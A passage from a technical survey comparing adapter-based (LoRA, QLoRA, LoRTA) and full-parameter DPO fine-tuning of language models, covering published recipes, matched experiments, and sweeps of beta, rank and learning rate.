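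Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train all the weights, with the original Zephyr settings. AlpacaEval rose by 11.2 points at 7B, 10.6 at 13B and 8.5 at 70B, and MMLU moved by half a point at most. But TydiQA fell by 1.9, 13.5 and 17.8 points respectively. They suggest it fell because the training data were mostly English.

An adapter might prevent that loss if it limits drift. QLoRA had preserved more of the TydiQA score in SFT, so a DPO run with an adapter at 13B or 70B would have been an informative test.

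### Ai2's later DPO runs

Since Tülu 2, Ai2 has switched to a length-normalized version of the loss, which divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens $|y|$:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\frac{h(y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{h(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right]\right)$$

This changes the scale of beta. If both answers have 250 tokens, a beta of 5 in this loss is equivalent to 5/250 = 0.02 in the standard one. For answers of this length, Ai2 therefore held its models twice as tightly as the Zephyr handbook recipes, which use a beta of 0.01, even though the raw values differ by a factor of 500.

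The table includes the settings for Tülu 3 and those in *Olmo 3* (2025). The "Think" models write out long reasoning before they answer.

| Model | DPO loss | Learning rate | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2, all sizes | Standard | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Length-normalized | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Length-normalized | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Length-normalized | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 |
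| Olmo 3 32B Think | Length-normalized | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 |

For OLMo 2, Ai2 tried five DPO learning rates between 8 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, and 2 × 10⁻⁶ worked best. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), these models needed much higher learning rates than the Llama-based Tülu 3.

Ai2's full-parameter learning rates therefore differ by a factor of almost 30. Even the rates for the two 7B Olmo 3 models differ by a factor of 12.5, although the models have the same architecture and beta. The rule of thumb that LoRA needs ten times the full-parameter rate is little help when the full-parameter rate comes from another model's recipe.

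Ai2 could have used adapters, because *open instruct*, the code repository behind these models, has supported LoRA and QLoRA fine-tuning since September 2023, two months before it gained a DPO script. The DPO code now has a LoRA option too. In *Reference logprobs cache (DPO)*, camilablank shared the reference log-probabilities for a LoRA run on 259,922 pairs that starts from the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B Instruct, but posted no scores. Ai2's DPO documentation gives commands for reproducing the Tülu 3 8B model and two OLMo 2 models on four nodes each, but lists no adapter recipe.

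According to the same documentation, Ai2's script precomputes the reference's log-probabilities, so it does not keep a second model in memory during training.

### Hermes 3

Hermes 3 is a set of chat models that Nous Research made from Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. In *Hermes 3 Technical Report*, Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang (2024) describe full-parameter SFT followed by DPO with a LoRA adapter. They chose the adapter to avoid holding both a policy and a reference model in GPU memory, which they considered especially important for the larger models.

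The adapter took less memory, but full-parameter DPO of the 405-billion-parameter model would probably also have fit on the hardware Nous Research had used for SFT, if the reference log-probabilities were computed beforehand and stored. Full-parameter training at that size needs about 6,500 GB for weights, gradients and optimizer states, and Nous Research had already met that need with 16 machines, each with eight 80 GB GPUs. A 16-bit reference model takes 810 GB, more than the 640 GB on one of those machines, but it doesn't need to stay in memory during training once its log-probabilities are stored.

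The adapter had rank 32, alpha 16 and dropout 0.05, and covered all linear layers. The learning rate rose to a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁶ over nine warm-up steps, then decayed linearly. The optimizer was RMSProp, which cancels the constant beta in the gradient, as Adam does. Nous Research also used NEFTune, which adds random noise to the token embeddings during training.

The table compares the 8B model before and after DPO.

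| Benchmark | SFT | SFT and adapter DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 8.18 | 8.27 | +0.09 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.43 | 58.69 | +2.26 |
| AGIEval, exam questions | 40.17 | 41.26 | +1.09 |
| IFEval, precise instructions | 66.17 | 66.70 | +0.53 |
| GPT4All, seven reasoning tests | 72.03 | 72.30 | +0.27 |
| BIG-Bench, varied hard tasks | 44.57 | 43.04 | −1.53 |

Teknium and colleagues call the effect moderate but positive. The MT-Bench gain is too small to mean much with only 80 questions, and the IFEval gain amounts to about three of its 541 prompts. The TruthfulQA score improved the most, but the report does not name the preference data, which may include TruthfulQA prompts, as UltraFeedback does. The gains were negligible for the 70B and 405B models, and Nous Research released their SFT checkpoints instead.

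This does not establish that the adapter failed. Full-parameter DPO raised Tülu 2's AlpacaEval score by about 10 points, but Teknium and colleagues did not report AlpacaEval for Hermes 3. On MT-Bench, the only chat test the two teams share, full-parameter DPO lowered the 7B Tülu 2 model's score from 6.30 to 6.27, so the Hermes adapter did slightly better. At 70B, Tülu 2 gained 0.40 points from DPO, but it started at 7.49, while the Hermes 3 SFT model was already at 8.99 out of 10 and had less room to improve.

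At least four explanations fit the negligible gains:

- Rank 32 may be too low for the change that the preference data call for.
- The learning rate may be too low. It is six times Tülu 2's full-parameter rate but only 1.5 times OLMo 2's, and the alpha of 16 halves the adapter's output at this rank.
- The preferred answers may be no better than what the larger models already wrote after SFT.
- The benchmarks may not measure what DPO changed.

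A full-parameter run on the same pairs would help separate these explanations. If it also gained nothing, the likely cause would be the data or the benchmarks. If it gained a lot, the likely cause would be the adapter or its learning rate, and a few more adapter runs at higher rates could show which. Without a full-parameter run, the Hermes result doesn't show whether the adapter captured everything in the data or very little of it.

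The results are some evidence against a simple shortage of parameters as the explanation. At rank 32, an adapter on every linear layer has about 84 million parameters in the 8B model and 414 million in the 70B model, yet the larger adapter brought a smaller gain. Other explanations remain possible. The reward margins that Nous Research plotted for the 8B run do not help to choose between them, because the report does not give the beta needed to convert the margins to nats.

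### Memory and borrowed evidence

Developers with less hardware usually say they chose an adapter to save memory. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) describes DPO training of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that answers questions about AI policy. The team stored the base weights in 8 bits and trained a LoRA adapter so that the run would fit on one 40 GB GPU. Full-parameter DPO with the usual Adam set-up would have needed almost three times as much memory as that GPU has, even without a reference model.

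*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) adds a second reason. The researchers used LoRA for every run because they had limited compute. They wanted to check a few runs against full-parameter training but lacked the memory. Instead, they relied on Thinking Machines' finding that LoRA at rank 64 is nearly indistinguishable from full-parameter training. That finding comes from SFT and reinforcement learning, not DPO.

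The choice of an adapter could affect their conclusion. They trained models for safety, then for helpfulness, and measured how much of the safety remained. The safety-trained model was the reference in the second stage. If an adapter limits drift from that model, full-parameter training might have removed more of the safety.

### Comparing a new adapter with a released model

Released recipes are good evidence that a method can work and a useful guide to which settings to try first. Hermes 3 8B shows that DPO with a rank-32 adapter can avoid seriously lowering scores on six benchmarks, and Tülu 2 shows that full-parameter DPO can be stable at 70B. The recipes don't reliably show which method is better, because the developers also chose different data, SFT models, learning rates and tests. Developers are also more likely to release runs that went well.

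One way to compare adapter and full-parameter DPO with little compute is to train an adapter from a released SFT model and test it against the developer's own DPO model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) includes such a comparison for OLMo 3.1 32B. The researchers trained a rank-64 adapter on 5,000 of Ai2's preference pairs and tested how well the model could detect artificial changes to its own internal activity. With a beta of 0.1, the adapter model scored 14.4 points, against 9.8 for Ai2's DPO model. An adapter trained on a small sample can therefore change at least one behaviour more than the official DPO run did. But the adapter run also differed from Ai2's in using the standard DPO loss and fewer pairs, and the result depended on beta. The adapter model scored 5.8 with a beta of 0.01 and about zero with 0.5, both below Ai2's model.

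The same researchers also trained adapters on Gemma 3 27B, and the best one scored 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's official chat model. They attribute the gap to stages or data in Google's training that they could not replicate. The final Olmo 3 models also reflect more than their DPO stage, because Ai2 follows DPO with reinforcement learning, which it found works better after DPO than directly after SFT.

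Scores vary even when the same training recipe is rerun. Ai2 reproduced its Tülu 3 8B DPO model with the published script and found it roughly on par with the original, with slight differences on some benchmarks. A difference between two released models has to be clearly larger than that before the adapter is worth considering as a cause. Isolating the adapter's effect requires adapter and full-parameter runs from the same starting model on the same preference pairs, such as those in the open Marin project's *DPO LoRA Codex Logbook*.

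## Experiments that compare adapter and full DPO directly

Two experiments from 2026 each trained a small model with both adapter and full-parameter DPO, and their results disagree. Ferrara and colleagues found that an adapter trained at ten times the full-parameter learning rate closely reproduced a full-parameter run of a 0.5-billion-parameter model. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) found full-parameter training 1.6 points more accurate on GPT-2, but this gap existed before DPO began, which weakens it as evidence about DPO. Neither team repeated its adapter runs with other random seeds, and both models are far smaller than those people usually train with adapters.

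### What a fair comparison needs

The adapter and full DPO runs should start from the same complete SFT model and use the same preference pairs, loss, beta and reference model. If each method starts from its own SFT model, the final scores mix the effects of SFT and DPO.

Each method also needs its own learning rate, as in Thinking Machines' experiments. If the highest or lowest rate tested gives the best score, the sweep should go further in that direction. The final comparison should use different data from that used to choose the rate.

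*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) shows how much the learning rate can affect a comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning, although it used supervised training, not DPO. It trained models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, with 15 seeds per method. In the first test, LoRA averaged about 2 points below full fine-tuning. After the researchers chose a learning rate for each method on separate validation data, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, and the two were statistically equivalent to within 1 point. Most of the change came from LoRA, which gained 1.88 points. The standard deviation of its scores across seeds also fell from 1.99 points to 0.65.

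That spread suggests how many seeds an experiment needs. If both methods have a standard deviation of 0.65 points, single runs of two equally good methods will typically differ by about 0.9 points. The standard error of the difference between their averages is 0.53 points with three seeds each and 0.24 with 15. A small experiment that finds no difference does not show that the methods are equal. To show that, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and then rule out a difference that large, as *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* did with a margin of 2 points.

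A full-parameter DPO run could also score badly because its weights are stored only in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, and many of its updates are lost to rounding. Ferrara and colleagues kept a 32-bit copy of the weights because this happens at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Near 0.02, for example, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a step of 0.0000005 is rounded away. An adapter is less exposed to this problem because its $B$ matrix starts at zero, where bfloat16 can represent very small numbers, and its learning rate is usually higher.

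### A preference for certain names

Ferrara and colleagues studied how DPO picks up the biases of the people who label the data. They took 7,177 pairs of answers from UltraFeedback and added signatures to most of them, using first names that earlier research had classified as typical of women or men and of Black or white people. Sixty simulated annotators then voted on the pairs. On average, they favoured woman-coded and Black-coded names, whatever the quality of the answer.

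The SFT model had no such preference. When asked to sign an answer, it gave woman-coded names a total probability of 0.498 and Black-coded names 0.517. Any later shift therefore came from DPO, and the size of the shift measures how strongly DPO learned from the labels. (Here, learning more strongly is undesirable, but that doesn't matter for comparing the two methods.)

Before using LoRA on larger models, the team compared it with full-parameter DPO on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. All runs started from the same SFT model, which was also the reference model, and used a beta of 0.1 and 1,000 steps with 32 votes per step. The adapter had rank 32 and alpha 64 and covered every linear layer.

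| Run | Learning rate | Woman-coded names | Black-coded names | KL per token | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | None | 0.498 | 0.517 | None | −3.30 |
| Full-parameter DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.964 | 0.992 | 0.037 | −2.75 |
| Adapter DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.952 | 0.988 | 0.038 | −2.71 |
| Adapter DPO | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.032 | −2.46 |

The judge is a reward model that scores the answers with the signatures removed, and higher scores are better. A KL of 0.037 nats per token adds up to about 8 nats over an answer of 213 tokens, the average length for the full-parameter model.

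At ten times the full-parameter learning rate, the adapter came close to full-parameter DPO on all four measures. Ferrara and colleagues describe the match as within seed noise, which slightly overstates the match for woman-coded names. There, the full-parameter result had a standard deviation of 0.002 over three seeds, and the adapter's result was 0.012 lower.

Differences between probabilities close to 1 also look smaller than they are. In log-odds, full-parameter DPO shifted the two preferences by about 3.3 and 4.8 nats, while the adapter shifted them by about 3.0 and 4.3, roughly 9% less. Interpolating between the two adapter runs suggests that a learning rate 12 to 14 times the full-parameter rate would have matched full-parameter DPO more closely. This estimate rests on only two runs, but it is close to the factor of 15 that Thinking Machines found for very short runs.

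The adapter and full-parameter runs agree partly because the team chose the adapter's learning rate to reproduce the full-parameter run. Still, they tried only two rates, and choosing a rate to match the name preferences would not automatically make the KL divergence and the judge's score match too.

The adapter also reproduced full-parameter results for BA-DPO, the team's modified version of DPO, but only at the lower of two learning rates. BA-DPO trains an extra number to represent the annotators' bias, so that the policy does not learn it. With full-parameter training, BA-DPO removed 90% of the shift towards woman-coded names and 79% of the shift towards Black-coded names. With the adapter at 5 × 10⁻⁶, it removed 93% and 84%. At 2 × 10⁻⁵ it removed only 72% and 55%, because the policy learned the bias before the extra number had grown large enough to account for it.

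### How far the runs were from the optimum

The adapter run at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ produced larger shifts than the full-parameter run, which brought it closer to the optimum of the DPO loss without exceeding it. Some pairs in the dataset contained the same answer twice, signed with different names. In these pairs, woman-coded names were preferred with log-odds of 0.95 and Black-coded names with log-odds of 0.70. The formula for the optimal margin given earlier divides these log-odds by beta, which gives optimal shifts of 9.5 and 7.0 nats. The full-parameter run reached 3.3 and 4.8 nats, and the adapter run reached 5.5 and 6.1.

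Another of the team's experiments suggests that the full-parameter runs stopped early. The team trained the biased DPO model back towards balance with the same full-parameter learning rate and number of steps. The model covered only about two thirds to three quarters of the intended distance, and the team attributed the shortfall to the length of training.

So the experiment compares an adapter run with a full-parameter run that had not finished learning. It is good evidence that a rank-32 adapter can follow the same path as full-parameter training for 1,000 steps. It does not show which method would do better at its own best learning rate, because the team tested only one rate for full-parameter DPO in this comparison.

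The same gap makes the result on drift hard to interpret. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, the adapter learned the annotators' preferences more strongly than full-parameter DPO, scored better with the judge, and drifted less (a KL of 0.032 against 0.037). But a full-parameter run at, say, 2 × 10⁻⁶ might have done the same.

It is also unclear whether the difference in KL is real. The KL had a standard deviation of less than 0.001 across three full-parameter seeds, which would make a difference of 0.005 large, but elsewhere in the paper the team treats KL estimates below 0.01 as noise. They also estimated the KL on text generated with settings that exclude the least likely tokens, so it is not quite the KL of the policy itself. The judge's score of −2.46 is inside the 95% interval for full-parameter DPO over three seeds, −2.63 ± 0.28.

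### Paraphrase detection with GPT-2

Feng and Yang trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. They had 283,011 labelled examples for training and 40,430 for evaluation. For DPO, the correct label was the preferred answer and the wrong label the rejected one.

| Method | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after SFT and DPO | Gain from DPO |
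|---|---|---|---|
| Full-parameter | 89.87% | 90.05% | 0.18 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 87.70% | 88.48% | 0.78 |
| Gap | 2.17 | 1.57 | |

Full-parameter training led LoRA by 2.17 points after SFT and by 1.57 after DPO. Feng and Yang conclude that full-parameter training beats LoRA whichever training objective is used. That is true of the final scores, but DPO improved the LoRA model more, perhaps only because it had more left to learn. The full-parameter model's gain from DPO amounts to about 73 of the 40,430 evaluation examples in a single run, so it could easily be noise.

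The SFT comparison was not well tuned for LoRA. In a separate three-epoch test, full-parameter SFT reached 89.24% with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. LoRA used 2 × 10⁻⁴, only four times as high, and reached 85.67% at rank 4, 86.34% at rank 8 and 85.15% at rank 16. Feng and Yang do not report trying other LoRA learning rates in this test.

The DPO settings were even less favourable to the adapter. Feng and Yang tried three learning rates on the full-parameter model and used the lowest, 5 × 10⁻⁶, for all later DPO experiments because it did slightly better. Those experiments appear to include the adapter run, so the adapter probably had the same learning rate as the full model instead of one about ten times higher. The full-parameter model might have done better with an even lower rate, which they didn't try.

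It is also questionable how much this experiment tests DPO. The loss printed in the paper has no reference model. It is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log P_\theta(y_w|x) - \log P_\theta(y_l|x)]\big)$$

With only two possible labels, the difference in brackets is the model's log-odds for the correct label, $z$. The ordinary classification loss used in SFT is $-\log\sigma(z)$. With beta at 0.2, the printed DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(0.2z)$, the same loss with the log-odds scaled down. If the code follows this formula, the DPO stage was more supervised training. That would explain why GPT-2 reached 89.46% with DPO alone, whereas the base model behind Zephyr learned nothing from DPO when it had skipped SFT.

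Feng and Yang also trained GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets. They conclude that full-parameter training was better for this task too, but their results tables don't list LoRA scores separately. DPO improved the score by at most 0.28 points on a 100-point scale of textual overlap. At the sampling temperature they used, the SFT model's score had a standard deviation of 0.28 points between random seeds. With effects this small, even a perfectly matched comparison could hardly detect a difference between LoRA and full-parameter DPO.

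### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Ferrara and colleagues | Feng and Yang |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | GPT-2, 124 million parameters |
| What DPO teaches | A preference for certain names | Whether two questions match |
| Start of DPO | One shared SFT model | A separate SFT model for each method |
| Adapter learning rate in DPO, relative to full-parameter | 10 and 40 times | Apparently the same |
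| Adapter rank | 32 | 8 |
| Length of DPO | 1,000 steps | About 2,200 steps per epoch, for several epochs |
| Seeds for the adapter | 1 | 1 |
| Measure of drift | KL per token | None |

The use of separate SFT models explains the most, because Feng and Yang's entire final gap was present before DPO. It doesn't explain why LoRA did worse in SFT.

Poor tuning could well explain the 2.17-point gap on GPT-2. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* removed a gap of almost the same size, also on a classification task, by choosing better learning rates. That doesn't prove the GPT-2 gap would disappear too, but nobody could rule it out without a learning-rate sweep.

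A shortage of adapter capacity is less likely, since rank 16 did worse than rank 8. If the adapter covered only the matrix that produces the queries, keys and values in each of GPT-2's 12 blocks, which is PEFT's default for this model, it would have 294,912 parameters at rank 8. At the 2 bits per parameter used earlier, it could store about 590,000 bits, roughly twice the information in the 283,011 labels. The paper does not list which layers had adapters, but covering so few could still have made learning harder, as it did in the supervised experiments with attention-only adapters.

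Model size may also matter. Feng and Yang suggest that adapters may be more useful in larger models, and in Tülu 2 the gap between QLoRA and full-parameter SFT was smaller in larger models. However, both DPO experiments used small models, and neither varied the size. GPT-2 is also much older than Qwen2.5 and had far less pretraining, so it may need larger changes to learn a new task.

The effect of the task is harder to predict. In SFT, Ivison and colleagues found QLoRA closer to full-parameter training on classification tests like MMLU than on open-ended writing, which suggests that paraphrase detection should have been the easier case for LoRA. But MMLU mostly tests knowledge acquired before fine-tuning, while the GPT-2 model had to learn a fine distinction from hundreds of thousands of examples. Learning to prefer some first names over others is a much simpler change, and a low-rank adapter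 may be especially good at it. The close match in the name experiment may therefore not extend to preferences about reasoning, style and factual accuracy all at once.

Measuring how much of the GPT-2 gap comes from tuning would take roughly 18 hours on one H100 GPU, based on the seven minutes or so per epoch that Feng and Yang needed. The experiment would start both methods from the same full-parameter SFT model and run DPO for five epochs, with three seeds at each of five learning rates, for a total of 30 runs.

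### Larger models

Matched comparisons are scarcer at 7 billion parameters and above, where people have the most reason to use adapters. Marie argued in *DPO Full Training vs. LoRA* (2024) that the effect of LoRA on DPO was still understudied. His article describes a setup with two adapters on a single base model. A fair test of this setup has to start the full-parameter run from the base model with the frozen reference adapter merged in.

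After their check at 0.5 billion parameters, Ferrara and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct only with adapters. An 8B adapter run needed 21.5 GB of memory at its peak and took seven to nine hours on one 80 GB GPU. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, full-parameter training of the same model needs 128 GB before activations, so it would not have fit on the hardware they used.

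Their results illustrate why comparing across models is misleading. The table gives the KL per token after ordinary DPO, averaged over three seeds. DPO on MultiPref, a dataset of preferences from real annotators, made answers longer.

| Model and method | KL, names data | KL, MultiPref | Extra tokens per answer, MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, full-parameter | 0.038 | 0.033 | 96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, adapter | 0.021 | 0.018 | 68 |
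| Mistral 7B, adapter | 0.031 | 0.030 | 82 |

The Mistral run used the same adapter settings as the Llama run, but its KL was about 50% higher on the names data and 67% higher on MultiPref. The choice of model can therefore account for a difference nearly as large as the one between the full-parameter model and Llama, so the first two rows alone don't establish that adapters cut drift almost in half.

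Neither Ferrara and colleagues nor Feng and Yang tested whether DPO damaged the model's other abilities. The judge's score in the name experiment suggests that ordinary answers stayed good, but a model can write pleasant answers and still have lost knowledge or mathematical skill. An adapter run and a full-parameter run with equal KL could also lose different abilities, so a comparison would need each method's scores on tests like MMLU and GSM8K before and after DPO.

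### 4-bit and 16-bit adapters

A separate question is whether a 4-bit base model harms adapter DPO. This is easier to test at this size because LoRA and QLoRA both fit on one GPU. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* compares the two on 7-billion-parameter models, with the same settings and five seeds, but has no full-parameter runs.

In the study's DPO results on BeaverTails, a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, LoRA had a higher AlpacaEval score than QLoRA in seven of eight comparisons and a slightly lower MMLU score in seven of eight. The study describes the two methods as similar. If they were equal, one of them would lead by at least seven to one on a given benchmark about 7% of the time. The eight comparisons also share models and data, so they are not fully independent. These results suggest that LoRA learned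 a little more from the preferences than QLoRA but retained slightly less knowledge.

*Naive Preference Feedback DPO ELO Performance*, an informal report from a developer, advises more firmly against 4-bit quantization. The developer trained LoRA and QLoRA versions of one chat model on 30,000 to 120,000 preference examples and submitted them to Chaiverse, a platform that ranks models by users' ratings. The developer also reports that the LoRA models' ratings rose with the amount of data. But the LoRA runs used 32-bit precision, not 16-bit, and there was only one submission for each method and amount of data. The developer had also not yet checked how the hyperparameters affected training. The report is therefore much weaker evidence than the five-seed study.

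A 4-bit base might matter more in DPO than in SFT. In SFT, rounding errors that make the target text less likely increase the loss, so training can teach the adapter to correct them. In QLoRA DPO, if the reference is the same model with the adapter disabled, the policy and the reference contain the same errors. These cancel in the loss at the start of training, and DPO does not directly train the adapter to remove them. The earlier finding that QLoRA matched 16-bit training in SFT may therefore not carry over to DPO.

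Researchers could check this by testing the 4-bit and 16-bit SFT models before and after DPO. If the 4-bit model is worse by the same amount both times, rounding made it worse before DPO began, and DPO worked equally well on both models. If the gap widens during DPO, the 4-bit base is interfering with preference learning.

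## Sweeps of beta, rank and learning rate

Sweeps of DPO with adapters suggest that learning rate and beta matter more than rank. Halving beta from 0.1 to 0.05 made training stronger in one study and slightly lowered accuracy in another. Changing the learning rate by a factor of four or five from its best value lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points, as much as the worst choice of beta did. There is less evidence on drift because these sweeps measured behaviour but not KL divergence.

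### A grid of rank and beta

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, by Benjamin Plaut, comes closest to a full grid. It uses ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one model acts as an agent and another simulates its tools. A judge model scores each attempt from 0 to 3, separately for safety and helpfulness. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes drug without saying how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked for the dose instead and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

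To make preference pairs, Plaut had 27 models attempt every task and paired attempts whose scores differed by at least 2 points. Each run trained on the pairs from 72 tasks and was tested on the other 72, using a different judge from the one that scored its training data. The grid covered four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, ranks 16 and 64, betas of 0.05 and 0.1, five training sequences, two judges and three seeds. The 480 configurations took about 400 GPU-days.

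When training in two stages, such as safety and then helpfulness, Plaut merged the first adapter into the model before adding a new one. None of the trained models was quantized, which avoids the rounding problem described earlier.

The table gives the rank-16 scores, averaged over the four models and both judges. Before training, the models averaged 1.35 for safety and 2.22 for helpfulness.

| Training | Safety, beta 0.1 | Safety, beta 0.05 | Helpfulness, beta 0.1 | Helpfulness, beta 0.05 |
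|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2.18 | 2.39 | 1.69 | 1.48 |
| Helpfulness | 1.46 | 1.48 | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.05 | 2.24 | 1.83 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.12 | 2.13 | 1.70 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 1.97 | 2.13 | 1.71 | 1.67 |

With safety training alone, the lower beta raised the safety gain by about a quarter, from 0.83 to 1.05 points. The lower-beta model was safer in seven of the eight combinations of model and judge. But the loss of helpfulness grew too, from 0.53 to 0.73 points. The models lost 0.64 points of helpfulness per point of safety gained at the higher beta and 0.70 at the lower one, so lowering beta mostly traded more helpfulness for more safety at a similar rate.

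Beta mattered less than the choice of model. At a beta of 0.05, safety training raised the score by 1.27 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 0.79 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Helpfulness training is a poor test of beta because it left average helpfulness unchanged at both values of beta. Plaut says that ineffective helpfulness training could also explain the study's main result, that most of the safety gain remained afterward.

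### Whether rank and beta interact

For rank 64, Plaut gives exact figures only for persistence, the share of the first training stage's gain that remains after the second. The safety gain is measured relative to a model trained only on helpfulness. A persistence of 100% means the second stage left safety unchanged, and 0% means it removed the whole gain. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Rank | Safety persistence, beta 0.05 | Safety persistence, beta 0.1 |
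|---|---|---|
| 16 | 84% (79 to 90) | 84% (76 to 94) |
| 64 | 80% (74 to 86) | 92% (83 to 102) |

At rank 16, beta made no difference to persistence. At rank 64, persistence was 12 points higher with the higher beta. The evidence is too weak to establish that the effect of beta depends on rank, though a larger adapter might need a higher beta. The difference between the effects at the two ranks is only about 1.5 times its standard error, treating the four figures as independent. Much of it also comes from one model, Mistral NeMo 12B, whose persistence at a beta of 0.1 was 64% at rank 16 and 92% at rank 64.

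Persistence is a ratio, so it can stay the same while both stages become stronger or weaker. It also becomes unstable when the first stage has little effect. For helpfulness at rank 64 and a beta of 0.1, Qwen's persistence was −132%, with an interval from −1,040% to −24%. The plotted scores are better evidence of the effect of rank, and Plaut describes them as roughly the same at both ranks. The correlation between gains in safety and losses of helpfulness was also nearly identical, with an R² of 0.77 at rank 16 and 0.75 at rank 64.

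Alpha was 32 at both ranks, so the adapter's multiplier fell from 2 to 0.5 as the rank rose. The theory given earlier predicts that rank matters little in that case, at least in short runs. All runs used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the grid cannot show whether either rank would have done better at another rate.

### One setting at a time

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, varied beta, rank, learning rate and number of epochs in turn. They trained Ministral-8B to prefer answers supported by the supplied documents, and refusals when the documents did not contain the answer. The training data had 2,540 pairs, so three epochs in batches of 16 took about 480 updates.

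A test pair counted as correct if the policy gave the preferred answer a higher total log-probability than the rejected one. The untrained model scored 56.8% on this measure. The reward accuracy in DPO logs is different because it first subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities.

The default settings (a beta of 0.1, rank 32, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and three epochs) gave an accuracy of 73.7%. The table gives the accuracy when only one setting was changed from its default.

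| Setting changed | Value | Accuracy | Difference from default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 0.01 | 70.1% | −3.6 |
| Beta | 0.05 | 71.8% | −1.9 |
| Beta | 0.2 | 72.9% | −0.8 |
| Rank | 8 | 71.0% | −2.7 |
| Rank | 16 | 72.2% | −1.5 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 70.5% | −3.2 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 72.1% | −1.6 |
| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 69.4% | −4.3 |
| Epochs | 1 | 69.8% | −3.9 |
| Epochs | 2 | 72.5% | −1.2 |

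Each row is a single run. Franzone and colleagues trained with three different seeds on a later version of the training data, which gives a rough estimate of the noise. Those runs scored 71.6%, 71.9% and 72.7%, a standard deviation of 0.6 points. If the sweep was equally noisy, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. In that case, the changes of 3 or 4 points are probably real, the gap between betas of 0.1 and 0.2 could easily be chance, and the gap between ranks 16 and 32 is borderline.

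Two further problems make the default look better than it probably is. Every row is compared with the same default run, so if that run scored a point too high by chance, every alternative looks a point worse by comparison. Franzone and colleagues also ran the sweep on the test pairs, so the best score is partly due to selecting on those pairs. With only 373 pairs, each accuracy has a 95% interval of about ±4.5 points, although comparisons between runs on the same pairs are more precise.

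This effect of beta is the opposite of that in the ToolEmu grid, where 0.05 had a stronger effect than 0.1. The difference in measures may explain this, since a policy can move further in the trained direction and still rank unfamiliar pairs less accurately, especially after seeing 2,540 pairs three times each. The OLMo 3.1 experiment in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, described earlier, also had its best result at a beta of 0.1, with lower scores at 0.01 and 0.5.

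Franzone and colleagues attribute the low score at 0.01 to the model forgetting how to follow instructions, citing a drop on the pairs that test conciseness. This is weak evidence of forgetting. The untrained model favoured short answers, so it did well on conciseness and badly on completeness, and the drop could mean that training had weakened this preference. Measuring KL divergence or testing instruction following would help distinguish the two explanations.

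The rank results are also hard to interpret because alpha apparently stayed at 64, making the multiplier 8 at rank 8 and 2 at rank 32. If anything, the smaller adapters took larger steps, so their lower scores might reflect either a lack of capacity or an unsuitable learning rate. Franzone and colleagues found no improvement at rank 64, and the ToolEmu grid also suggests there is little to gain from going that high.

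### Very small adapters

*LoRTA* (Hounie, Kanatsoulis and colleagues, 2024) also varied rank in DPO, but with an unusual adapter. Ordinary LoRA gives each weight matrix its own pair of thin matrices. LoRTA builds the corrections for all layers, attention heads and types of attention matrix from one shared set of factors, so its ranks are not equivalent to LoRA's. When both methods adapt two attention matrices per layer in Llama 2 7B, a rank-64 LoRTA adapter has 274,000 parameters, about half as many as a rank-1 LoRA adapter.

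Llama 2 7B was trained with LoRA and with LoRTA for one epoch on a public set of preference pairs, using a beta of 0.1. At rank 1, LoRA reached a DPO loss of 0.44 on held-out pairs and a score of 4.08 on MT-Bench. LoRTA reached 0.43 and 4.14 with 4,000 trainable parameters instead of 524,000. These results are too close to show which method is better, but both losses are well below the 0.69 of a policy before DPO training.

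At the 2 bits per parameter used earlier, the LoRTA adapter could store only about 8,000 bits. That left little room to memorize individual pairs, so it must have learned something general about the difference between preferred and rejected answers. This supports the idea that some datasets' preferences need very little capacity, though a broader or subtler set might need more than 4,000 parameters.

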